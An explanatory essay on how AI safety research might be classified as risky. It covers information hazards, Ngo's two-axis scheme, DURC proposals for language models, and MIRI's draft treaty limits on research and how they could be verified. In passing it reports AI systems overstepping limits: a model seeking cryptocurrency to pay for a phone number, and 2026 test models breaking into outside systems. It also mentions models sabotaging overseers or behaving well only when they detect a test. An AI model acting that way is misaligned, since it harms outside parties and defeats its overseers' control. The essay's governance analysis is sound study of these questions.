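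Bostrom's subtypes help a team decide what to leave out of a paper. *Types of information hazards* lists data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen; idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details; and attention hazards, where the danger comes from drawing notice to something already known. Removing the code from an AI paper deals with a data hazard but not with an idea hazard. For example, just learning that RLHF worked would have been useful to researchers who had thought it impractical.

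The definition covers only true information, but a language model may also learn bad behaviour from fiction. It also doesn't apply to an experiment that causes harm before anyone publishes the results.

"Exfohazard" is a narrower term from alignment forums. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* defines it as information that is safe for individuals to know but dangerous if widely known. Its main example is insights into AI capabilities, so the term fits the worry that a safety paper will help hasty competitors. The post also says that alignment researchers disagree widely about where the danger lies and can't tell which of them is right.

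The term can cover almost everything. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, called basically all AI research potentially exfohazardous, because far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and they have more money. A label that applies to every paper can't help a reviewer choose among them, though Leake's argument may be a reason to publish less. Secrecy may also fail. In the discussion of *publishing alignment research and infohazards*, one participant suspected that few security measures would keep out a determined government, so researchers who shared secrets within a small group might in effect be sharing them only with powerful spies.

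"Risk-increasing research" is the plainest of these names. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* does not use the phrase, but it warns that measures meant to improve safety may accidentally increase overall risk. The name can cover both RLHF and a test in which a model breaks into a company's systems, because it doesn't require a malicious user, a new property or a publication. But applying it requires a forecast of whether the research will increase risk. Lawyers can avoid this difficulty by naming research after how it is treated rather than the danger it poses, as a draft treaty on superintelligence does with "restricted research".

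The name "gain-of-function research" also doesn't specify which risk increases. This matters because some work, such as research on corrigibility, may lower loss-of-control risk but raise misuse risk. "Research that may raise loss-of-control risk" is longer but specifies the risk, and the word "may" shows that the classification is a forecast. A funder who rejects a project on this ground should still explain to the applicants how their work could lead to a loss of control.

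## How have researchers proposed to sort their own projects?

The researcher planning a project is usually the first person who has to decide whether it counts as risky. A common shortcut is to divide AI research into alignment and capabilities, and to worry only about capabilities. In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) argues that this division is confused, and proposes sorting projects by how researchers go about them instead of by what they will lead to.

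### Why Ngo rejects the simple split

Ngo accepts "capabilities" and "alignment" as descriptions of AI systems. Today, a model that improves at one task tends to improve at many others, so people can sensibly discuss its general capabilities and ask separately what goals it has. The words are harder to apply to research. In the usual sense, a project counts as alignment research if it will help make AI more aligned, which depends on what other people do with it later.

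Good research often turns out to matter in fields that the researchers weren't thinking about. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars arrived at laws that govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all life. Ngo expects the same of any big advance in understanding neural networks. RLHF is one of his examples of alignment work that advanced capabilities or might do so. Others are:

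- Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI. It can catch misbehaviour, but companies will probably also need it to produce good training data once people can no longer label a model's answers correctly by themselves. AI critics have already found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data with a rating of "flawless".
- Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows but does not state. The same methods might draw out what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has implicitly learned about how proteins fold.
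- Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept its work on this secret because it thought the results could advance capabilities.

Even if researchers could forecast a project's effects, they would disagree about which effects are good. People who think alignment is extremely difficult, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, tend to see most existing research as useless or harmful. Christiano, who is more hopeful, has defended work on RLHF. The two could classify RLHF differently even if they agreed on how it affects a model.

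Ngo's third objection is that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. He calls it applications research, because it improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to help much elsewhere. A better program for sorting parcels, for example, does not bring superintelligence any closer. Ngo therefore finds it very misleading to compare the number of alignment researchers with the number of people in AI. Steiner's comparison of 300 with 300,000 has this weakness, although Steiner partly corrected for it by looking at one subfield.

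### Ngo's two axes

If nobody can reliably sort projects by their consequences, a reviewer has to use features that are visible now. One feature Ngo chooses is attention to worst cases. Most machine-learning researchers try to improve a model's average performance, whereas alignment researchers want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mainly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. A failure rate of one in a thousand is acceptable when the failure is a travel chatbot's wrong answer, but not when it is a model sabotaging its overseers.

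Ngo compares this work to computer security. Ideally, every programmer would build secure software, but security takes different skills and gets neglected unless some team has it as its main job. Similarly, companies are under pressure to give up some worst-case safety for better average results.

Ngo's other axis runs from engineering, which aims to make things work, to science, which aims to understand how they work. Scientific understanding alone is too broad a test, because much of the research on training algorithms mainly helps people design better ones. Ngo therefore divides science into behaviourist and cognitivist approaches, terms he takes from psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied how rewards and punishments shape what animals do, and thought that science could not study mental states. Cognitivists study what goes on in the mind. In AI, a behaviourist studies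 how training affects a model's outputs, and a cognitivist studies the processing inside the model that produces them. Ngo favours the cognitivist approach because a model's motives can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. He argues that when a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, it becomes hard to predict what it will do without studying that processing.

Combining the axes gives a table with nine places. The middle column is an intermediate step between average and worst cases.

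| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. Researchers in concept-based interpretability look for the parts of a network that represent an idea, such as honesty, and those in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps by which the network reaches an answer. Ngo calls work near the bottom right alignment research and work near the top left capabilities research, with a spectrum in between. RLHF is one step from scaling and three steps from agent foundations.

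Ngo admits that these placements are subjective. Researchers have done rigorous science on adversarial robustness, for instance, but he files it under engineering because the best defences are makeshift. He also expects the placements to change as the field does.

The table is a better guide to what alignment researchers should work on than to what could do harm. Agent foundations is in the corner furthest from capabilities, yet MIRI kept its work on the subject secret for fear of advancing capabilities. Adversarial robustness is in the worst-case column, although people building a dangerous system would need robustness too. A reviewer who used the table to decide what was safe to publish might approve both without further scrutiny.

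### Four axes, or the researcher's own goal

A reviewer on LessWrong thought that Ngo was pointing in the right direction, but reframed both of his axes and added two more:

- "Gears-level vs. surface-level" replaces cognitivist versus behaviourist. Gears-level research explains the mechanism behind a result. Looking inside a system isn't enough, since a researcher may find that changing one parameter of an algorithm improves its performance without learning why.
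- "Robust vs. fragile" replaces worst-case versus average-case. Fragile methods work if people can afford failures and can repair the system after each one. People need robust methods when they can't afford even one failure.
- "Two-body vs. one body" is new. Alignment relates an AI to a person, and people are often confused about what they want, so researchers have to understand both.
- "Precise vs. vague" is also new, and favours mathematical statements over informal ones. Precision does not guarantee insight. Scaling laws, for example, can predict how much a model will improve as it grows without explaining the improvement.

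The reviewer wasn't sure that precision needed an axis of its own, because robustness seems to require it.

The reviewer conceded that on most of these axes, the better kind of research also helps capabilities. The argument for preferring it is that surface-level, fragile work is often enough to build stronger AI but probably not enough to align it. A company can make a chatbot smarter by trying things and keeping whatever works, but it can't align a superintelligence that way if the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again. This is a good reason to prefer careful research, though such research can still do harm by advancing capabilities.

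The reviewer would once have added that researchers should begin with theories that nobody can yet use to build an agent, just as someone assembling a dangerous machine should put in the part that makes it dangerous last. This consideration has more to do with danger than any of the four axes, but the reviewer now thinks there may be too little time to work in that order.

Another commenter preferred to sort research by its main goal. Work would count as alignment research if the researchers were mostly trying to learn how to make AI aligned, and as capabilities research if they were mostly trying to make it more capable. The commenter argued that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects because people usually state their motives. Ngo replied that this definition would count training a leading model as alignment research if a team did it to study the model's alignment. He also feared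 that grants would go to people who voiced the right beliefs, although many great discoveries came from people who were simply curious. The commenter answered that the definition was meant to encourage researchers to change what they work on, and that funders should still judge a proposal by whether it looks useful.

Stated purposes also deserve some caution. In 2005, for example, researchers published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) reports that the paper gained a statement of its fundamental purpose, protecting public health, only late in revision. The purpose may have been sincere, but a reviewer sorting by declared aim could have classified two drafts of the same paper differently.

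### DURC for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis tell this story as part of a proposal, published in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in 2024, to extend dual use research of concern (DURC) from the life sciences to generative AI. They suggest limiting "dual use" to technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through "malevolent or negligent use", and reject the term's widest meaning, under which a kitchen knife would qualify. Including "negligent" use means the definition also covers harm that nobody intended.

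The researchers then adapt seven criteria that a US biosecurity advisory board issued in 2007. The board's criteria closely resemble the seven outcomes in the 2026 biology policy. The last column of the table compares the adapted versions with the two risks.

| Criterion in biology | Version for language models | Risk it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful agent | Persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks | Misuse |
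| Disrupted immunity | Fact-checking and watermarks fall behind; models insert errors that are hard to detect | Misuse and malfunction |
| Resistance to treatment or detection | Unpredictable or undetectable behaviour, without any obvious robust means of control | Malfunction; closest to active loss of control |
| Greater stability or spread | Models disguise malicious code, and produce toxic or false text faster than people can control its spread | Misuse and malfunction |
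| Wider range of hosts | Low costs allow more people to carry out attacks | Misuse |
| More susceptible hosts | People come to depend on AI and lose trust in other sources of information | Misuse, with some bearing on passive loss of control |
| New or revived agent | New abilities lead to new harms, such as automated phishing | Misuse |

The criteria mostly concern misuse. Three of them mention output or behaviour that is hard to control, but none describes an AI system that resists being shut down, acquires resources or hides from its developers. One likely reason is that Grinbaum and Adomaitis regard AI systems as agents only "by projection", meaning that people attribute agency to them. A reviewer can worry about loss of control without settling whether AI systems are truly agents. When Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, the consequences for outsiders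 were the same either way.

A more basic problem is that the proposal is too broad to sort projects. It applies the criteria to language models as a technology and concludes that research on them can be considered DURC. That category includes both work on a better spelling corrector and an experiment in evading monitors, so it doesn't help a reviewer distinguish between them. The breadth matters less for the proposal's other purpose, which is political. Grinbaum and Adomaitis don't want to prohibit the research, and they see symbolic value in a label that makes governments recognise how much language models affect society.

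The original criteria achieved little in biology. The advisory board's guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of possible damage. Laboratory biologists could not apply this language, although lawyers and regulators could. A reviewer of AI research would probably struggle even more, since biologists at least have past epidemics to help them judge what is credible.

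### Interpretability research

Interpretability research is hard for every scheme to classify. Researchers can study how a model works without making it any stronger, and auditors hope to use the results to catch a model that is lying. However, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares (2023) expects alignment and capabilities to be intertwined. He compares language models to an old computer program that seems to run smoothly until somebody reads the code and finds decades of hacks and coincidences. If models are like that inside, an engineer who understood one well enough to correct its goals could probably also remove whatever made it slow or unreliable. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed the same worry in 2023 when considering whether researchers should publish mechanistic interpretability work.

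Ngo describes a more immediate way interpretability could improve capabilities. Activation steering, a form of representation engineering, may get more capable behaviour out of a model without further training.

Experts can disagree completely about the value of the same work. In the discussion of his post, Ngo said that Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, had done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he found Olah's work interesting but close to irrelevant to alignment, roughly as relevant as the work of the best capabilities researchers. They were judging published papers, some of them years old, which is easier than reviewing a project from its proposal alone.

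Decisions about publishing are easier to make for particular findings than for the whole field. Suppose a team identifies the internal activity that occurs when a model detects a likely test. Auditors at other companies could use the finding to check whether their own models' good behaviour is genuine. If the same team finds that a third of a model's layers do almost nothing, publishing would mainly make models cheaper. The case for publishing the first finding is stronger, although a careless developer might train a model until this activity disappeared without removing the model's ability to detect tests. Soares's worry applies most strongly to a deep understanding of models that nobody yet has, and less to most of the partial findings that researchers publish now.

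### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Some tests measure whether a model could break into a network, help make a weapon or copy itself to another computer. Ngo's table doesn't list these tests, but they would probably go beside AI control because they examine behaviour to find worst cases. Ngo points out that testers who try to provoke rare misbehaviour find only as much as their skill allows. A model may therefore pass because the testers weren't skilled enough.

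In their DURC proposal, Grinbaum and Adomaitis treat such tests as part of the remedy. They recommend standard tests for intentional abuse and independent human testers for unintentional harm, with the results published alongside the model. They do not consider that a test may itself be risky research. The accidents of 2026 happened during tests of this kind.

Publishing the results also creates a risk that depends on the level of detail. A score shows that a model can find serious flaws in software, but an attacker could use the prompts and tools behind the score to make the model do so. The compromise that CSIS recommends, disclosing enough for an audit but no instructions for misuse, suits such tests.

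### Where the schemes agree and differ

The table shows how each scheme applies to both kinds of research. It includes two approaches from the debate over measurement: Hendrycks and Mazeika's comparison of safety gains with capability gains, and Steiner's technology tree.

| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Interpretability | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's two axes | Attention to worst cases and to a model's internal workings | Close to alignment if mechanistic, less so if concept-based | Fairly close to alignment |
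| The reviewer's four axes | Mechanisms, robustness, people as well as AI, and precision | Favoured if it explains a mechanism, but usually leaves out people | Mostly surface-level |
| The researcher's goal | Why the researcher is doing the work | Alignment or basic science, depending on the person | Alignment, if that is the tester's reason |
| DURC for language models | Harms the technology could cause | Of concern, like other research on language models | A safeguard |
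| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Measured effects on safety and capabilities | No capability cost until somebody uses it to improve a model | No capability cost unless testers train the model |
| Steiner's technology tree | Later technologies that need the result | Depends on what other builders still lack | Depends on whether the test shows others how to build something |

Under all of the schemes except DURC for language models, most interpretability research and most dangerous-capability tests would rate fairly well. The reasons differ, though, and this matters for unusual projects. If a team published an interpretability tool that made every model 10% cheaper to run, Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements would detect that drawback, but Ngo's axes would not. If a mathematician published a theory that nobody could apply for ten years, the measurements would detect no effect, and only the technology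 tree would prompt anyone to ask what the theory might lead to.

The schemes all sort research by its subject, purpose or results and pay little attention to how safely people carry it out, which is a serious omission. If two teams ran the same cybersecurity test, one on a sealed network and the other on a network with a forgotten connection to the internet, every scheme would put both tests in the same category.

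### Voluntary and conference review

Conferences and laboratories can apply such judgements to other people's projects. In its paper checklist, the NeurIPS conference asks authors about possible harms and whether they have safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The checklist can change what authors release, but they fill it in after the work is finished, so it can't prevent an accident in an earlier test.

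Laboratories can step in sooner because they decide which experiments to run. But most of the voluntary limits they have described, such as MIRI's secrecy and Anthropic's decision to keep some research private, apply to what they publish. For loss-of-control risk, a review before a training run or test would often be more useful, because someone can still correct a faulty reward or close a network connection at that point.

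Biologists have argued for years about whether scientists can review their own work. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, supporters of self-regulation think it can protect society without sacrificing openness if scientists take part in good faith. Opponents say that even sincere scientists may not be competent to assess security risks. In AI, the companies that would review the research also have a conflict of interest, because they have products to promote.

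Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn that stricter review could stop people from publishing models openly and make compliance hard for less established researchers. A large company can hire staff to complete the forms, but a doctoral student may choose another topic, which would make AI less safe if the original topic was a way to detect deceptive models.

### How reliable are these judgements?

There is little evidence on how well anyone can tell in advance that a safety project is dangerous. The closest evidence is about judging a project's quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had AI models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety projects and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match about half the labels, and would reach 60% on 92 pairs only about one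 time in 25. The best model therefore probably had a little real ability to judge proposals, although testing several models makes a lucky score more likely. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one below it.

These figures are about merit, and danger may be easier or harder to judge. Some dangers are obvious, such as an unrestricted internet connection. Others depend on what competitors will do with a result in five years, and experts have less practice at forecasting that than at recognising a well-designed experiment. People disagreed with the labels in nearly a quarter of cases even on the more familiar question of merit, which is another reason for caution.

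An error rate of that size is a particular problem when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous and that a reviewer classifies 77% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones correctly. The reviewer will catch about 15 dangerous proposals, miss about five, and wrongly flag about 225 harmless ones. Only about one in sixteen flagged proposals will be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a flag from a first reading should lead to a closer look, not directly to a refusal.

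Researchers who believe that their own project advances capabilities a little and alignment a lot are usually counting on benefits that haven't happened yet. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* observed that this makes it possible to reach any conclusion, and that people will want to conclude that their own work does good. An outside reader is less likely to have this bias, but may have the opposite one if approving a dangerous project would bring them more blame than rejecting a useful one.

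The categories also imply a moral judgment. Forum user thomasw, in *thomasw s shortform*, suspects that people who argue about whether somebody does alignment or capabilities research are often really wondering whether that person is good. If so, a researcher whose work is called "capabilities" has a reason to defend the whole project, even when a reviewer only wants one experiment moved to a computer without internet access.

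## How would a binding rule classify AI research?

Nobody has to accept how researchers classify their own projects, but a law or treaty needs categories that officials can apply even to people who dispute those categories.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its fifteen draft articles are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely, which might take decades. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. No government has adopted the draft, and the team acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

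The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its main rule would limit how many operations, or individual calculations, a developer could use to train a model. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

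### What the draft restricts

Article VIII adds limits on research. It covers only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues list four categories:

- Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power needed.
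- Ways to spread training across many places so that someone could build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the limits on operations.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Researchers could still work freely on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, as long as the work did not advance general abilities. This exemption would cover much of what Ngo calls applications research.

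All restricted research would be either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to international review. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The list of banned activities is long so that a company cannot escape the rule by hiring an engineer in one country to operate chips in another.

The draft does not specify which work in the four categories is controlled and which is prohibited. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would set that boundary, answer researchers' questions about it and revise it as the field changed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body that contains the division could change the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

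### The version published with the book

MIRI also published a version called *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This version has the same overall plan but restricts more research and distributes power differently.

| | Version for the book | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for training leading models | Any improvement in capabilities, or in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI | Significant gains toward superintelligence, or dramatic savings in computing power |
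| Training on ordinary computers | All methods optimised for consumer or widely available hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the limits |
| Approaches other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Specific applications | No exemption in the research article | Permitted and encouraged |
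| Final decisions | A council of 15 countries, usually by majority | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Tracking of researchers | Their jobs and whereabouts | Their jobs |

The paper's wording would leave many harmless projects unrestricted. A method that made chatbots 5 percent cheaper to run would count as restricted research under the book's version but probably not under the paper's. However, the book's broader rule is easier to apply. An inspector can often tell whether a method improves efficiency at all, but can't tell whether the improvement is "dramatic" until someone sets a threshold.

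### Why limit research as well as computing power?

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary here because AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one would still allow progress through the other.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. If nothing interrupted the trend, people would eventually be able to train dangerous models on home computers. Governments would then have to monitor those computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their limits on research are partly meant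 to avoid this much wider surveillance.

The threefold figure, from a 2024 study, may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper about combining benchmarks into one index, put the gain at about sixfold a year, which would shorten the four years to about two and a half. Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that progress in algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities.

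Faster progress strengthens the case for limiting research, but it also makes the draft's limits look dated. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the scale of several strong models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. After one year of sixfold progress, a developer could match that model with fewer than 10²⁴ operations. The draft lets officials lower the limits, and they would probably have to do so before the draft took effect.

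Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years' progress at the threefold rate. Officials would have time to see steady improvement making the limits obsolete, but they might not if there were another advance like the transformer.

An approach to AI other than today's deep learning might need far less computing power, and inspectors who watched only large groups of chips could miss it. This is the most speculative of the three reasons, since nobody has built such a system, but the possibility is hard to ignore in a treaty meant to last for decades.

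### Where alignment research falls

Article VIII does not mention alignment research, although the plan depends on it. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the restrictions if, among other conditions, alignment researchers have been solving problems for years. The book's version lets countries contribute money for research on alignment and interpretability. Both versions allow exemptions from the training limits for activities such as safety evaluations, but neither exempts a safety project from the research rule if the project improves capabilities.

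A safety project would therefore face the same test as a commercial one. Under the paper's wording, the rule would probably classify some familiar cases as follows.

| Project | Likely treatment under Article VIII |
|---|---|
| A successor to RLHF that makes general-purpose models much more capable | Restricted, whatever its inventors want |
| A tool for finding deception inside an existing model | Unrestricted, unless it also shows how to train much stronger or cheaper models |
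| A small model that researchers train to deceive, using known methods | Unrestricted |
| A test of whether an existing model can break into computers | Unrestricted, even on a badly isolated network |

The last case is a gap if the aim is to classify everything that may lead to a loss of control. Article VIII is about creating superintelligence, so it does not cover accidents with existing models. The agreement's training limits would probably have kept companies from building the models that broke into outside systems in 2026, but only if they had taken effect in time.

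The training limits would also affect safety work that Article VIII does not restrict. For example, training each of the four models in Tice and colleagues' study of self-fulfilling misalignment took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. American and Chinese inspectors would have had to approve all four runs, and every technique the researchers used, even adding stories about well-behaved AI, would have had to be on an official list.

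Smaller experiments would not be subject to this. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers trained each model for about half an hour on a single chip, whereas one H100 would need about 117 days to reach 10²² operations.

### Outcome or intent?

Article VIII classifies research by what the research would do. If a safety researcher and a product engineer ran the same robustness experiment, the Research Controls division would give them the same answer. A rule based on intent would stop the engineer but not the safety researcher, and the engineer's company could get around it by renaming its work "safety research".

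Judging research by its outcome has a disadvantage, because somebody has to predict the outcome. A researcher may honestly expect a method to make a model more truthful and find that it makes the model much better at everything. For such cases, the draft requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, much as the 2026 biology policy requires scientists to report unexpected gains.

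Intent still matters in two parts of the plan. If someone trains a model above the limits without permission, the agreement presumes they are trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove a motive. Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries might extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build it. An honest mistake and a secret project could therefore both count as violations but lead to very different punishments.

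An outcome-based ban can also be defined by the final catastrophe. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Two months before the draft was published, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) argued in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that such a ban could not work, because nobody could show that a system met the definition until it was too late. Hernandez wants strict liability, meaning a company would break the law by reaching a measurable earlier stage, regardless of its intentions or whether anyone was harmed. Nuclear inspectors use this kind of threshold when they look for 8 kilograms of plutonium. Possible equivalents in AI include a system's demonstrated ability to copy itself or acquire resources.

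Part of the MIRI draft meets this standard because an inspector can count chips and operations, but Article VIII does not because it uses words such as "materially" and "significantly" without numerical thresholds. Hernandez also disliked limits on computing power, expecting companies to work around them as they work around tax law.

tsvibt (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, had asked whether vague definitions are really fatal, since ordinary law is full of them. Hernandez answered that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence. This is a good argument against waiting for courts to settle the meaning afterwards. It is weaker against a rule that researchers can ask about in advance, as they could under the MIRI draft, although they would then depend heavily on the officials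 who answered.

### Could anyone enforce the categories?

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, takes up enforcement and leaves open which research to ban. The June 2026 paper lists 28 possible ways to check compliance or make violations less likely, in four groups:

- To find secret projects, governments could protect and pay whistleblowers, gather intelligence, interview researchers and run sting operations.
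- At known AI companies, inspectors could work on site, use AI to review code, and read research plans before the work starts.
- At monitored data centres, they could check whether training runs use new methods and whether anyone is using a model to do banned research.
- Countries could also try to prevent the development and spread of AI systems that are able to do AI research themselves.

Scher reports a finding by a colleague, Peter Barnett, that shows why monitoring chips isn't enough. Barnett estimated how much computing power was needed to invent the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. The draft starts monitoring only above the equivalent of 16 H100s, roughly the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. Scher knows of no method that could reliably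 find every group of eight chips in the world.

Inspectors therefore can't enforce a research category by locating hardware alone. They have to examine code, documents and people, so the category must describe something they can recognise in those sources. They could check whether a training program uses a technique missing from an official list. They would find it much harder to judge from the program whether the technique "would significantly increase model capabilities", because that may require a large experiment that the agreement forbids. Scher also warns that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, which limits what anyone can learn from reviewing plans.

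Inventing a method is only part of the work, which makes Barnett's finding less discouraging than it first looks. Many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in large ones, and the benefits of some of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. A secret team with eight chips would eventually want a large data centre, where inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method. The team could avoid this only with a large, secret data centre of its own, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem of all.

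A ban would also deter people whom inspectors never visited. Scher guesses that effort on leading AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, because most scientists obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Both points become weaker as AI systems take over the research. A copied model needs no salary and can't blow the whistle as a worried employee can. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed letting people run existing models freely because those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. OpenAI's agents now complete many of their research tasks without help, so an agreement made now would have to control what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher suggests automatically screening all of a model's inputs and outputs, but this works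 only on monitored chips, and a model can run on relatively few chips.

### Objections

The MIRI team concedes part of the complaint about vagueness. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that harmless and dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart. According to the paper's notes, its definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers. The team prefers a broad text that experts can update, because a ban on machine learning alone would encourage people to seek superintelligence by other means. This is sensible for a treaty, but it would give a doctoral student choosing a four-year project little assurance that the work would stay legal.

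On free inquiry, Scher and colleagues point to earlier limits on science. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A voluntary precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do some experiments with recombinant DNA.

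Scher and colleagues say that such precedents show a measure is feasible but don't show that it will work for AI. They hope to do negligible damage to research outside AI but accept that restrictions within AI may have to be somewhat broad. Nuclear secrecy is an imperfect comparison, because ordinary businesses had little use for bomb designs, whereas millions of people use general-purpose AI and would lose improvements to it.

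Under the proposed surveillance, governments could track researchers' jobs, put monitoring software on their work computers and give them polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could abuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The remedies include automatic checks that show inspectors only possible violations, and greater reliance on whistleblowers, who intrude on fewer people. Scher and colleagues also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. That makes the plan more feasible but does not justify it. Their better argument, about home computers, is that watching some tens of thousands of specialists now may spare everyone else from being watched later.

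Another objection is that the agreement concentrates power in two governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their argument supports choosing the agreement over an unrestrained race, but not choosing two vetoes over the 15-member council in the book's version. They chose the smaller body because no agreement could work without the United States and China, and because fewer members can change the rules faster. The vetoes could also obstruct safety research. If either government distrusted a new alignment technique and kept it off the approved list, nobody in the coalition could use it in a training run above 10²² operations.

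The remaining objection is that a halt could stop some of the safety research it is supposed to make time for. Some people would prefer a short pause in which AI systems do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be unable to solve alignment, and systems that could solve it might already be misaligned. A long halt would give human researchers more time, but it could keep them from studying failures that appear only in models more capable than the ones they have.

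If alignment research were automatically exempt, every company would be tempted to claim the exemption. The draft allows a compromise in which the Research Controls division classifies safety projects that improve capabilities as controlled instead of prohibited. Researchers could then continue under supervision, with someone outside the project watching for the point at which it became too dangerous. The draft does not require this classification, so the decision would fall to officials who have not yet been appointed.
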